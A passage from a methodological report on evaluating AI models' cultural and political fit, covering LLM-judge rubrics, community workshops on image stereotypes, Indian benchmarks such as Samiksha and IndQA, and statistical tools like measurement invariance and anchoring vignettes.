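Grice's maxims, which favor direct, explicit and brief replies, are the part of FRANZ most likely to build one culture's preferences into the score. Pawar and colleagues acknowledge that communities value these qualities differently, and that a judge may mark appropriate indirectness or elaboration as a fault. A reply that spends a paragraph on condolences before explaining how to register a death could lose points for unnecessary detail, even where going straight to the paperwork would seem rude.

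For this reason, the researchers compare maxim scores only between models within a country. This avoids claiming that replies to Turkish questions are worse than replies to American ones, but the bias remains within each country. If Turkish users prefer a gradual, elaborate answer, the model that ranks first for brevity in Turkey may suit them least.

The FRANZ judge also departs from Grice's maxim of quality, which tells speakers not to say what they believe to be false. The judge instead checks whether the reply explains its statements, so it passes falsehoods that are well explained and fails correct facts given without an explanation.

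A simple remedy would be to ask people from each country to rate a few hundred replies for clarity and length, then rewrite the rubric until the judge's ratings match theirs. Each country would then have its own rubric, which would fit its users better but make comparisons between countries harder.

### A laboratory's rubric for political tone

AI companies also write rubrics for tone, which they can use to train their models as well as to test them. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes one with five axes:

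| Axis | The fault |
|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's view beyond factual disagreement, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes |
| User escalation | Echoing and amplifying the user's political stance |
| Personal political expression | Presenting political opinions as the model's own |
| Asymmetric coverage | Stressing one side where several views are legitimate and the user did not ask for one side |
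| Political refusals | Declining a political question without a valid reason |

The first two axes concern how the reply treats the user. If someone writes that the country is "being invaded", a reply that mocks the phrase invalidates the user's view, and one that adds talk of hordes escalates it. A reply can do either without a factual error, so a ground-truth check would miss both.

The test has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic. The versions are neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, emotionally charged liberal and emotionally charged conservative. An LLM judge, GPT-5 thinking, scored replies from 0 (no bias) to 1. The models tested were GPT-4o, o3, GPT-5 instant and GPT-5 thinking, all since superseded. The two GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30 percent lower than the older ones. The models stayed close to neutral on neutral and mildly slanted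 questions and showed moderate bias on charged ones. The most common faults were personal opinions, one-sided coverage and escalation.

OpenAI reports that charged liberal questions pulled the models away from neutrality more than charged conservative ones did. In the published examples on border policy, the charged liberal question asks why "we" fund "racist border militarization" while children die, and the charged conservative one asks why the country does not use the military to make its borders safer. These questions are not equivalent, so the difference in neutrality could come from how provocative they are rather than from their politics. Matching the pairs for intensity beforehand, using ratings by people from both sides, would make the comparison fairer.

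The judge was also one of the models under test. OpenAI used its own reference answers to check the judge's scores, but it gives no figure for agreement with human raters. Even the reference answers did not score zero, which shows that the rubric is strict but also means that zero is not a realistic target.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's replies in real use show any political bias. That estimate covers all replies, including recipes and code. If one reply in a hundred concerned politics, an overall rate of 0.01 percent would mean that 1 percent of political replies were biased.

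The questions are in American English, with topics taken from US party platforms and cultural debates. OpenAI says early results suggest the same axes work in other regions, but it publishes no data on this. Asymmetric coverage would be the hardest axis to transfer, because someone has to decide which views are legitimate, and countries disagree about that on subjects such as monarchy, blasphemy and abortion.

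Auditors can also ask users whether they perceive a slant. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly saw some of the most popular models as left-leaning. A small change to the prompt made many of the models more neutral, and more users trusted the result. Users' judgments have their own bias, since people may call a reply neutral because they agree with it, but they can reveal slants that a company's rubric does not cover.

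## Judgements by community members and observation of chatbots in use

In most of the audits above, researchers decided what makes an answer good, and the people concerned only supplied data for comparison or had no part. Even the native speakers who labelled CEDAR's scenes had to choose from fourteen emotions the researchers had listed. An auditor can instead ask the people a model serves to choose the questions, write the criteria or score the answers.

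Four projects did this to different degrees. Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, held workshops in South Asia on AI-generated images. Kiden, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Communities*, had people from eight countries rate AI-generated images of their own country. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot of Samiksha, an Indian project that tests chatbots' health advice. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) presents a test of knowledge and reasoning about Indian culture.

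| Project | Who chose the questions or prompts | Who wrote the criteria | Who scored the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qadri and colleagues | Participants | Researchers, from participants' discussions | Participants, mostly in comments |
| Kiden and colleagues | Researchers, after workshops | Researchers, after workshops | Researchers and 16 people from the same countries |
| Samiksha pilot | Paid data workers, on topics suggested by health organisations | Researchers, from interviews with those organisations | Paid data workers, with two LLM judges for comparison |
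| IndQA | Indian experts, after which OpenAI filtered the questions | The same experts | A model |

IndQA was the only one of the four projects in which people from the communities wrote the final rubric, and those people were specialists. In the other three, researchers turned what people told them into criteria, and in Samiksha much of what people said did not end up in the criteria.

### Five ways to get a picture wrong

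Text-to-image models turn a written description into a picture. Qadri, Shelby and colleagues (2023) had already argued in *AI's Regimes of Representation* that such models can reproduce an outsider's view of South Asia. For the later study, local research partners recruited 37 people in Sri Lanka, Pakistan and India, seeking members of both minorities and majorities.

Each participant wrote prompts about places and events they knew, such as Punjabi women in front of a mosque in Lahore. The researchers generated the images, and the participants commented on them alone. The researchers deliberately did not define a "good" representation. The participants then met in groups for about four hours to compare their views and try out new prompts. Finally, the researchers sorted the transcripts and comments into recurring themes, which gave five criteria:

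| Criterion | What it covers | Example from the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | A real object looks wrong | The Lotus Tower, a Sri Lankan landmark, has the wrong shape |
| Missingness | Something expected is absent | Pictures of Sri Lanka never show a beach |
| Specificity | Details belong to another group or region | Women in Pakistan wear dresses more typical of Arab countries |
| Coherence | The parts do not fit together, or break a custom | People go boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship |
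| Connotation | The picture implies something unwelcome | Every Pakistani man has a beard, as in a Western stereotype |

Qadri and colleagues call an evaluation "thin" if it covers only what anyone can observe in a picture, and "thick" if it also covers what the picture means to the people in it. The distinction comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A thin description of a wink is that one eye closed, while a thick description adds that it was a signal to a friend. A thin evaluation is enough for a picture of the Lotus Tower, because there is only one such tower. The researchers want both kinds used, each where it fits.

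The study covered only images, but the criteria seem to suit text too. For instance, Baluta's complaint that no Romanian reply mentioned *parastas* is about missingness, and a chatbot that brings up filial piety when a Confucian user's bicycle breaks has a problem with connotation.

The workshops also recorded why people disagreed. In Pakistan, one participant wanted the pictures to show women in traditional clothes because most women wear them in the bazaar, although she dresses differently herself. Another objected that all the pictures then showed the same culture, and suggested that one in four could show a more modern woman. On a five-point scale, their ratings might have averaged out at "neutral", whereas the transcript preserves both reasons and a suggestion that a developer could act on.

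Other differences came from gaps in knowledge. Two participants described quite different ways of celebrating the festival of Nauroz, and a third had never heard of it in Lahore or Karachi. Discussion can close such gaps, but it can also pull quieter people towards the most confident speaker's view. The individual comments, made before the discussion, offer some protection against this. If an auditor publishes both the comments and the discussion, readers can see who changed their mind.

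### Stereotypes that offend and stereotypes that don't

Kiden and colleagues originally planned a checklist of cultural features for a benchmark. They held three online workshops with 34 people, 29 of whom described themselves as experts, and came away with a different plan. Participants warned against a universal test, and several said that images felt "off" without being able to say why. The researchers therefore designed a procedure with six steps:

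1. Each evaluator writes a short statement about their age, background and cultural membership.
2. The team agrees on the prompts.
3. Each evaluator writes down what the images should and should not contain.
4. The team generates at least three images per prompt.
5. The evaluators score every image.
6. They discuss the results as a group.

The third step is worth copying because evaluators who state their expectations before seeing any output are less likely to adjust their standards to what the model produced.

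Members of the team, together with 16 outside evaluators, tried the procedure on their own countries: Ireland, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, South Korea, Switzerland and Uganda. The study's total of 59 participants apparently includes nine of the researchers. The team used Google's Gemini app to generate 312 images of subjects such as breakfasts, birthdays and families. The evaluators rated how well each image matched their expectations and how it made them feel, and marked whether it was stereotypical or demeaning.

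Community members found stereotypes in nearly three quarters of the images and marked about half of those as demeaning. The Swiss group called every image of Switzerland stereotypical and none demeaning, while the Ugandan group called 60 percent of theirs demeaning. The Swiss explained that the pictures matched the idealised image that Switzerland promotes to tourists. The Ugandans feared that images of grass-thatched huts, which appeared even when the prompt named the capital, would keep tourists away. An audit that only counted stereotypes would have rated the Swiss pictures worst, even though the Swiss group found none of them demeaning.

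Emotional ratings can also mislead by missing objections that people raise in discussion. The Irish group laughed at pictures of people gazing at pints of Guinness and gave the family scenes fairly positive ratings, but in the discussion they described the constant drinking as a series of microaggressions.

Agreement within groups averaged 0.53 in Pakistan and −0.06 in Nigeria on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means agreement no better than chance. The Pakistani and Irish groups, whose members agreed fairly well, consisted of women of similar ages, so high agreement may show only that the auditor recruited similar people.

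Disagreement between evaluators can also be the most useful result. Three Swiss evaluators scored one picture 5, 4 and 1 out of 5 for coherence. The 1 came from the only German-speaking Swiss in the group, who recognised the man's lederhosen as Bavarian. The average of 3.3 hides this mistake, and a majority vote would have overruled the only person who spotted it. In the Nigerian group, the only woman, who was also the only member still living in Nigeria, found a picture demeaning that both men accepted. Her disagreement makes the group's low overall figure for demeaning images, 3 percent, hard to interpret. Auditors should publish each score with a short description of the person who gave it.

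All the prompts were in English, and with so few evaluators per country the percentages describe these groups and not whole populations.

### From interviews to a rubric for health advice

Samiksha is a joint project of Microsoft Research India, the Collective Intelligence Project and Karya, an organisation that pays people in India for data work. In the 2025 pilot, the researchers interviewed five health organisations about what people ask and what a good reply looks like. They grouped the topics into eight themes, such as maternal health and care for older people.

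Fifteen native speakers of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam then wrote 810 questions. Many concern family as much as health. One woman wants a vaginal birth after a caesarean, while everyone around her says it is time for another child. Another asks what to do when the older women at home recommend breastfeeding immediately after birth and the hospital's doctors prevent it. The researchers wrote no model answers, partly because such questions have no single correct answer.

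The organisations wanted chatbots to find out missing details first, reassure users without prescribing, and take the user's family into account. One organisation accepted slightly optimistic reassurance, but another asked for complete facts with references. The organisations reported that community health workers preferred short replies, while patients preferred longer, more comforting ones.

The rubric included little of this. Because the test used single replies and non-expert raters, the researchers reduced the advice to four criteria: clarity and fluency, helpfulness and relevance, accuracy, and completeness and conciseness. Raters answered "yes", "somewhat" or "no" to each. A clear, accurate but cold reply could get full marks. Health workers and patients also differ on completeness and conciseness, but the last criterion combines the two, so readers cannot tell from a score whose preference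 the reply met.

The raters could also express a view on tone in the voice note they recorded to explain every rating, and by comparing replies in pairs and picking the one they personally preferred, without any criteria. Overall they preferred Qwen3-235B, a Chinese model, to India's Sarvam-M, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B came last.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* gives the example of a woman who writes to a chatbot in a mixture of Hindi and English. She says her husband sometimes hits her and asks how she can be safe without sending him to jail. The chatbot answers in English with a section of the domestic violence law. A better reply, based on a helpline counsellor's experience, would offer her a confidential number where someone speaks her language. Another would explain that a protection order is different from prison. A rater using the pilot's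 criteria could mark the chatbot's reply down for relevance, but no criterion covers whether it acknowledged her fear.

### Can an LLM judge replace the raters?

Hamna and colleagues also had GPT-4o and Sarvam-M score the replies. The two models' scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only about 0.13 with the human raters' scores. Both models gave almost every reply high marks, while the human raters penalised missing information and awkward language. Sarvam-M preferred Qwen3's replies to its own, as the human raters did, while GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M's.

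A low correlation is not necessarily the judge's fault. If human raters disagree a lot, even a perfect judge cannot predict their scores well:

highest possible correlation = √(reliability of the human ratings)

Reliability here is the correlation between two independent sets of human ratings. If it is 0.25, a perfect judge would reach only 0.5.

*Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) helps to separate the two explanations. People from five African communities and several LLM judges rated AI-generated stories. The AmaXhosa and Kikuyu raters agreed among themselves about equally, with agreement scores between 0.60 and 0.63. Yet GPT-5.5's scores correlated at 0.51 with the Kikuyu ratings and only 0.28 with the AmaXhosa ones, so disagreement among raters does not explain the difference. Its correlation with the Hausa ratings was 0.70, so a developer who had validated the judge on Hausa stories would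 have been wrong to trust it on AmaXhosa ones.

Auditors can't solve the problem by adding LLM judges until they agree, either. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares 42 LLM judges with human labels from Samiksha and a second Indian benchmark, and argues that consensus among models does not mean they align with people.

Hamna and colleagues suggest that LLM judges rank large numbers of replies and that people check the riskiest. However, a judge that cannot detect what bothers people will not flag the replies that bother them, so people would also need to check a random sample of the replies that the judge rated safe.

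### Experts write the questions and the rubric

IndQA has 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. OpenAI worked with 261 Indian experts, among them a Telugu screenwriter, a professor of architecture and a chess grandmaster. The experts wrote each question with an ideal answer and its own list of criteria, and gave each criterion a number of points. A model then checks which criteria a reply meets:

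score = points for criteria met / total points

In a hypothetical question about a mourning ritual, naming the ritual is worth 5 points, explaining its meaning 3, and not confusing it with a neighbouring region's ritual 2. A reply that does everything except explain the meaning scores 70 percent. Another expert might consider the meaning more important than the name and swap those two weights, and the same reply would then score 50 percent. The experts reviewed each other's work until they agreed, which probably removed mistakes but left no record of such differences.

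IndQA has ideal answers, so it is closer to a ground-truth check than the other projects. This approach suits questions about temple architecture better than questions about how to comfort somebody. It also makes good use of specialists, since a typical user may not know when an answer about Odishan temples is wrong.

IndQA's scores do not show how well models serve Indians overall, because OpenAI kept only the questions that most of its strongest models at the time failed. This leaves room for future models to improve, but OpenAI points out that it may also put its own models at a disadvantage against other companies' models. The questions differ between languages, so a higher score in Tamil than in Odia does not mean that a model is better at Tamil.

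### Models that speak Hindi but don't share Indian opinions

Several countries are paying for models trained on their own languages, hoping these will suit local users better. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) tested six Indian models and six global ones. Most of the tests used questions from existing surveys and collections, and compared the models' answers with those of people in India and the United States.

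One test used 94 opinion questions on which Indians and Americans differ. For each question, similarity is one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance between two sets of answers, and the model's tilt is:

tilt = (similarity to India − similarity to the US) / (1 − similarity between India and the US)

The denominator is the distance between the two countries. This distance behaves like distance on a map, so the tilt always lies between −1 (as American as possible) and +1 (as Indian as possible). If a model has a similarity of 0.40 to India and 0.51 to the US, and the countries have a similarity of 0.50 to each other, the tilt is −0.11 / 0.50 = −0.22.

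Sarvam-M, the strongest of the Indian models, has the same average tilt. No model, Indian or global, tilted significantly towards India when asked in English without further instructions. Switching to Hindi moved two of the Indian models slightly to the Indian side.

A model can tilt towards American opinion without answering as Americans do. Military rule was called very bad by 17 percent of Indians and 63 percent of Americans, but Sarvam-M gave that answer a probability of 98 percent. This is closer to the American figure but more one-sided than either population. A closer match to Indian opinion is not obviously desirable here, since 53 percent of the Indian respondents thought military rule somewhat or very good.

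The paper's most striking claim is that an average American is a better stand-in for an Indian than any Indian model is. This claim is based on the ten-question map of values, which has the noise described earlier, and it holds only for the default prompts. With some other prompts, Sarvam-M was closer to India on the map than the United States is.

### Did local training help?

Comparing an Indian model with the global model it is based on is more informative, because it shows what the local training changed. Sarvam-M is based on Mistral 3.1, from France. On Indian etiquette questions that named only the country, such as whether one may pass the salt with the left hand, Mistral was right 61 percent of the time and Sarvam-M 35 percent. The test had only 29 questions, but the drop is large even for a test of that size.

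On 46 factual questions about India, Sarvam-M scored 79 percent and Mistral 81. The researchers mark this difference as statistically significant, but it amounts to about one question. It can be significant only if the 120 repetitions of each question are treated as independent evidence, and they aren't independent. The safe conclusion is that local training did not noticeably improve factual knowledge.

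India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology reports a more favourable result in *Inspect India Evals* (2026), where Sarvam-M beat larger models on Indian cultural knowledge. The two results are compatible, because Sarvam-M can outperform many rivals on knowledge of India even if that knowledge comes from Mistral.

Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the cause is a shortage of Indian text. Several of the Indian models learned to follow instructions by training on examples machine-translated from English, and such examples teach a model to discuss American subjects in Hindi.

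### Indian essays with an AI's suggestions

The researchers also observed models in use. They recruited 115 Indians to write about their favourite food, festival and public figure, and to write a request to their boss for leave. Some wrote alone, while others received suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M as they typed.

For food and public figures, 92 percent of Sarvam-M's first suggestions were not Indian. They included pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey. When one participant chose Indian Independence Day, Sarvam-M proposed a barbecue, as if it were the Fourth of July. Telling the model that the user was Indian made all its first suggestions Indian, but descriptions such as "spices that tell a story" still read like a tourist brochure.

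Software then measured how similar the essays were to those written without AI, and the average was 0.559 with GPT-4o and 0.575 with Sarvam-M. Whether this gap is large depends on how similar the unaided essays were to each other. Sarvam-M would have nearly restored the participants' natural style if that figure were 0.58, but would have barely helped if it were 0.70.

The researchers decided what counted as Western or exotic in the participants' essays. Some Indians do prefer pizza, so a suggestion that looked Western to the researchers could still have suited the writer. Asking the writers which suggestions sounded like them would have turned the experiment into a community judgement with little extra work.

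### Pairing a small group with a large survey

Agarwal and colleagues propose evaluations that are both "thick" and "wide". Before releasing a model, a developer would have a small group of local people discuss its output and would compare its answers with a nationally representative survey. The survey shows how common a view is, and the group explains what an answer means to people and what bothers them about it.

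Workshops and surveys can each catch errors in the other. If ten women in a workshop all dislike a chatbot's advice to put their careers first, the auditor can also ask them the survey's questions. If their answers are much more traditional than those of the country as a whole, their reaction may not be typical. Conversely, a model's views on divorce might match the national average in the survey, while the women explain that its advice ignores where a divorced woman would live.

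The pairing works only if the survey covers the subject. The World Values Survey has a question on confidence in universities but none on how to console a colleague, so an auditor studying affect may have to run a new survey. *Fluent but Foreign* uses large surveys and a writing experiment but no workshop, so the full combination remains a proposal.

### Friendly words that users found hurtful

All the people above gave their judgements at a researcher's request. *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) instead examined unsolicited online reactions to Comment Robert, a chatbot that replies uninvited to posts on the Chinese social network Weibo. Users share its replies in a community called the Robert Victims Alliance, which has over 390,000 members.

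The researchers collected 3,946 usable submissions from 2024. They separated each into the user's original post, Robert's reply and any reaction from the user. A commercial classifier from Baidu scored every part from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), and Google's Perspective software estimated how toxic or insulting Robert's replies were.

Robert's replies often scored as positive, with low average toxicity, and users' moods often improved after them. But some users who started out cheerful became angry, even when Robert's words looked supportive. The researchers reread a selection of exchanges in which users were upset and found misplaced jokes and exaggerated praise that felt like mockery. When one user complained about confiscated razor blades, an early version of Robert replied with a joke about self-harm. The toxicity scores missed such cases because the wording was light-hearted.

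In the study's opening example, someone hopes to win concert tickets in a lottery, and Robert wishes for every city on their "music map" to be sold out. A classifier labels this a good wish, but a fan without a ticket may take it as a bad one.

This is good evidence that classifiers can miss hurtful replies, but it doesn't show how often they do. People who join a "victims alliance" probably share the funniest and most offensive replies, and the researchers looked for problems among users who were already upset. The improvement in mood is uncertain too, because the same classifier scored the users' reactions. If a user wrote "how kind of you, Robert" sarcastically, the software may have counted it as gratitude.

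### What conversation logs leave out

Logs of ordinary conversations avoid some of this selection because they include dull exchanges as well as memorable ones. They also show how people ask questions in practice. The Samiksha team took 260 questions from the logs of a health chatbot and had data workers translate and adapt them. The questions were short and depended on earlier messages. In one, a user asked how to take "the shadow pill", probably Chhaya, an Indian contraceptive whose name means "shadow". The researchers left these questions out of the scoring because the questions made little sense alone. But the questions that workers invented were often less urgent than the ones people really ask, so leaving out the logged questions made the test tidier but less realistic.

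An auditor could compare languages by counting how often users rephrase a question, correct the chatbot or leave after one reply. These counts are hard to interpret without the users' own judgements. If 30 percent of German conversations and 20 percent of English ones ended after the first reply, the German speakers might have got what they needed sooner, given up sooner or asked simpler questions. Even a thank-you is ambiguous, since cultures differ in how openly people show disappointment.

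Logs also omit people who don't use a chatbot. One of the health organisations told the Samiksha researchers that its own chatbot had failed because health workers preferred to ask a colleague or search the web. Its logs would have covered only the few who used it.

Using a second model as the judge also leaves out users' own judgement. When Ceron and colleagues tested replies to real questions, an LLM judge decided which ones wrongly assumed American rules, and the people who had asked had no say. It would be better to ask a random sample of users a short question after a reply, in the language they were using, such as whether the reply fit their situation. Some would ignore it, but the sample would be less skewed than a sample of people who share screenshots.

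### Small groups, pay and the cost of starting again

Critics can fairly ask what 37 people, or three per country, can say about a culture. The answer depends on whether the auditor wants to discover problems or to count them. If a share p of a community would notice a problem, the chance that at least one person in a random group of n notices it is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one person in five would notice a problem, the chance that at least one participant notices it is 49 percent in a group of three and 91 percent in a group of eleven. Small workshops are therefore quite good at finding problems, but bad at measuring how many people mind them, because even a random group of 15 gives a margin of error of about 25 percentage points either way. Qadri and colleagues accept that thick evaluation does not scale easily, but reply that a large study with the wrong categories is not much use either.

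The formula assumes random recruitment, but researchers recruited all of these groups through partners, personal networks and organisations. Samiksha's fifteen question writers were between 19 and 36, all but one had studied beyond high school, and all used chatbots regularly. They may know little about the worries of an elderly farmer who has never used one. Even members of a representative group would disagree with each other. A participant in Pakistan said that ambassadors would want the best images of the country, while he and others wanted the stray cats and electricity poles.

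Auditors can make this problem visible, but they cannot remove it. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) includes a checklist for documenting how researchers chose evaluators, what they paid them, and whether they allowed for disagreement. Recruiting evaluators across known divisions, such as region, religion and age, and reporting each group's judgements separately would help more than adding evaluators.

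Samiksha paid data workers 10 rupees per question and 20 per evaluation, but paid nothing to the health organisations whose advice shaped the whole test. The researchers kept the interviews short because the organisations had little time and money, and plan to pay organisations as their involvement grows. Participants in the workshops held by Kiden and colleagues also worried that companies would extract cultural knowledge and leave communities with no control over it. Agarwal and colleagues argue that local universities and charities should keep the questions and norms themselves, decide who may use them, and be free to refuse. That would give communities bargaining power but would not pay anyone for their work, so a company that profits from their advice should also pay for it.

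Repeating the work for each new model also costs money. *PARIKSHA*, an earlier Indian project with 90,000 human evaluations of 29 models, planned to repeat its evaluation at regular intervals. The raters' fees are not the main obstacle. At Samiksha's rates, having one person evaluate a new model's replies to all 810 questions would cost 16,200 rupees, or less than 200 US dollars, and three raters per reply would cost under 600 dollars. Recruiting, training and supervising raters costs extra, and the total for fees is low partly because the rate of pay is low.

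An auditor can reuse the questions and criteria for several models and pay only for new ratings, but both will go out of date as customs change. One Indian participant objected to a picture of a Punjabi woman with her head covered because she no longer saw women do this. Her mother and grandmother had covered their heads, so a rubric written with her grandmother would have marked the picture as correct.

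## When scores can be compared across communities

Suppose raters in two communities score replies to bereaved people on a scale from 1 (no comfort) to 7 (great comfort). Local people wrote some of the replies and a chatbot wrote the others, and the raters do not know which are which.

| | Community A | Community B |
|---|---|---|
| Average for human replies | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Average for the chatbot's replies | 5.0 | 4.0 |
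| Spread (standard deviation) | 1.0 | 0.5 |

By raw score, the chatbot serves community B worse than community A (4.0 against 5.0). Compared with human replies, it serves A worse, because it scores 1.0 point below them in A and only 0.5 below in B. If the auditor divides each shortfall by the spread of that community's scores, both results are 1.0, and the chatbot seems to serve the two communities equally.

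Each calculation is correct, but we can't tell from the table which answer to believe. People in B may rarely give high or low marks, so that half a point from them means as much as a full point from people in A. Psychologists call this a response style. Other common styles are agreeing with almost any statement and favouring the ends of the scale. If a response style explains the figures, the standardised comparison is the fair one. But people in B may use the scale exactly as people in A do, and find all the replies less comforting and more alike. In that case, dividing by the spread would wrongly double B's shortfall.

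### What has to be equal

Psychologists who compare countries often describe a rating like this:

rating = intercept + loading × comfort + noise

The loading is how far the rating rises with each extra unit of comfort, and the intercept is the rating for a reply that gives none. Suppose that in both communities human replies give 3 units of comfort and the chatbot's give 2, but B's loading is half of A's:

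A, human replies: 3 + 1 × 3 = 6.0

A, chatbot: 3 + 1 × 2 = 5.0

B, human replies: 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5

B, chatbot: 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4.0

These are the averages in the table, although the chatbot comforts both communities equally.

Measurement invariance rules out such differences. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues against giving models tests designed for people, states it formally:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

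Here X is the rating, ξ is the comfort a person feels, g is her community, and F is the distribution of ratings. The equation means that people who feel equally comforted give the same mix of ratings in A and B. When an auditor compares a model's survey answers with a country's, the model is one of the groups, so the condition has to hold between people and the model too. *Position* uses a personality test to show that the condition can fail.

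Fischer and Karl (2019), in *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R*, distinguish three levels of invariance, each stricter than the one before:

| Level | What is the same in every community | What an auditor may compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions reflect the quality | No scores, only whether the quality has the same structure |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Correlations and patterns of averages |
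| Scalar | Also the intercepts | The averages themselves |

Metric invariance is enough to compare how far the chatbot's ratings fall below those of human replies in each community, because subtracting one rating from the other cancels the intercept. This works only if raters apply the same intercept to human and chatbot replies. Raters who mark down anything that looks machine-written would violate this condition, so auditors have good reason to hide who wrote each reply.

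To test for invariance, researchers force the loadings to be equal across groups and check whether the equations fit the data clearly worse. They then do the same with the intercepts. *Structural relationships between emotional intelligence, well-being, and psychological distress* reports these tests for students in Oman, Kuwait and Jordan. Equal loadings fitted about as well (p = 0.301), but equal intercepts fitted clearly worse (p < 0.001). Researchers can therefore compare how closely emotional intelligence is related to well-being in each country, but they can't tell which country's students feel best. All three countries are Arabic-speaking, so an audit that compares "Arabic speakers" with others may be averaging scores that are not comparable.

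Values surveys have the same problem. In *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014) discuss questions on human values from the European Social Survey that reached metric but not scalar invariance. They also examine a looser test that allows small differences between countries instead of requiring exact equality.

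Researchers disagree about whether national averages need to pass such tests. According to *Clusters of cultures*, Hofstede argued that his averages were comparable because he surveyed similar people everywhere, all IBM employees. Critics such as Eldad Davidov reply that only scalar invariance justifies comparing averages. The critics have the better case, since two IBM employees with the same job and education may still read a translated question or use the scale differently.

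Most of the audits described so far could not run the test, because auditors usually collect one score per reply and Fischer and Karl advise asking at least three questions about each quality. Auditors could also ask raters whether they felt understood and whether they would have wanted to receive the reply.

### Questions that change in translation

Sometimes most of a test works in every group but a few questions do not. A question shows differential item functioning when people with the same underlying ability or feeling have different chances of giving a certain answer, depending on their group. Fischer and Karl call this bias uniform if it shifts everyone in a group the same way, which preserves the order of people within the group. Non-uniform bias varies with a person's level of the ability or feeling and can change that order.

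Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, looked for such questions in two translated tests, one of mathematics and one of general knowledge. They used about 100 models, all with fewer than 20 billion parameters. In each language, they estimated the difficulty of every question from this equation:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

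Each language's scale was aligned with the English one using the questions whose difficulty ranking changed least between languages. The remaining questions were then tested to see whether they had become harder or easier.

On average, 48 percent of the tested mathematics questions and 32 percent of the general knowledge questions shifted significantly in difficulty. In Swahili, 69 percent of the general knowledge questions did. Across both tests, the average shift changed the chance of a right answer by about 22 percentage points. Difficulty was more stable in science and medicine than in other subjects, so questions about grief or family duty may well shift more than the tested questions did.

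This method misses shifts that are the same for every item. If a translation makes every question harder by the same amount, lining up the scales removes the change, so the test can't detect it. The same would happen if a community marked every reply one point lower.

Researchers often delete the questions that fail, but this can remove the differences an audit is meant to find. If "the reply acknowledged my loss" is closely tied to comfort in Germany and only loosely in the United States, dropping it makes the scores more comparable but less informative. Fischer and Karl recommend finding out why a question fails before removing it. They add that researchers may also conclude that the groups should not be compared, and they wish more researchers would do so.

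Models' own questionnaire answers also change with language. In *AIPsychoBench* (2025), models scored higher in Arabic than in English on questions about how much their self-worth depends on God's love, by an average of 20.2 percent of the maximum score. The scores alone don't show whether the models were answering as a typical Arabic speaker would or whether the translated questions were easier to agree with.

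### Fixed replies as a yardstick

Anchoring vignettes can reveal a response style that affects every question. They are short descriptions of fixed situations that all respondents rate along with their own situation. *Ensuring cross-cultural data comparability by means of anchoring vignettes* gives the example of a patient who waits for hours to see a doctor. If one group calls this "bad" and another "very bad", their ratings of their own doctors probably differ in the same way.

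In the opening case, the auditor could have both communities rate the same three replies, one cold, one polite and one warm:

| Fixed reply | A's rating | B's rating if it marks cautiously | B's rating if it marks as A does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Polite | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Warm | 6.0 | 4.5 | 6.0 |

In A, the chatbot scores 5.0, the same as the polite reply. In B, it scores 4.0, which matches the polite reply if B marks cautiously, but only the cold reply if B marks as A does. The fixed replies therefore let an auditor distinguish between two explanations that the first table could not separate.

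Weiss and Roberts (2018), in *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality*, tried the method with 423 people in Rwanda and 143 in the Philippines. The adjusted personality scores were more reliable than the original ones, but their correlations with life satisfaction hardly changed.

The anchoring vignette method assumes that everyone sees the fixed situation as equally good or bad, and that people use the scale the same way to rate that situation as to rate themselves. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* tested both assumptions in eight African and Asian countries, with questions on mobility and cognition for people aged 50 and over. Neither assumption held between countries, but the first held within some of them, so the method may be safer for comparing groups within one country than for comparing countries.

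Comfort is harder to hold constant across communities than mobility. A reply that dwells on a father's death may seem warm to many Germans and gloomy to many Americans, so it would be a poor vignette for comparing their ratings. A reply that ignores the death is a better candidate. Vignettes also take up raters' time. In *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested pictures as an alternative to long descriptions.

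### Judges that make different mistakes in each language

When software does the scoring, the auditor also needs to know how often it errs in each language. Suppose that 20 percent of a chatbot's replies are cold in both English and Telugu. An LLM judge catches 90 percent of the cold English replies but only 60 percent of the cold Telugu ones, and in both languages it wrongly flags 5 percent of the others:

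English: 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.22

Telugu: 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.16

Telugu speakers appear better served because the judge misses more of what is wrong with their replies. If people label a sample in each language, the auditor can estimate the judge's error rates and correct for them:

true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

For Telugu, this gives (0.16 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.20, as it should. A classifier needs the same correction. A weaker judge makes the denominator smaller, so small errors in the estimated rates produce large errors in the result.

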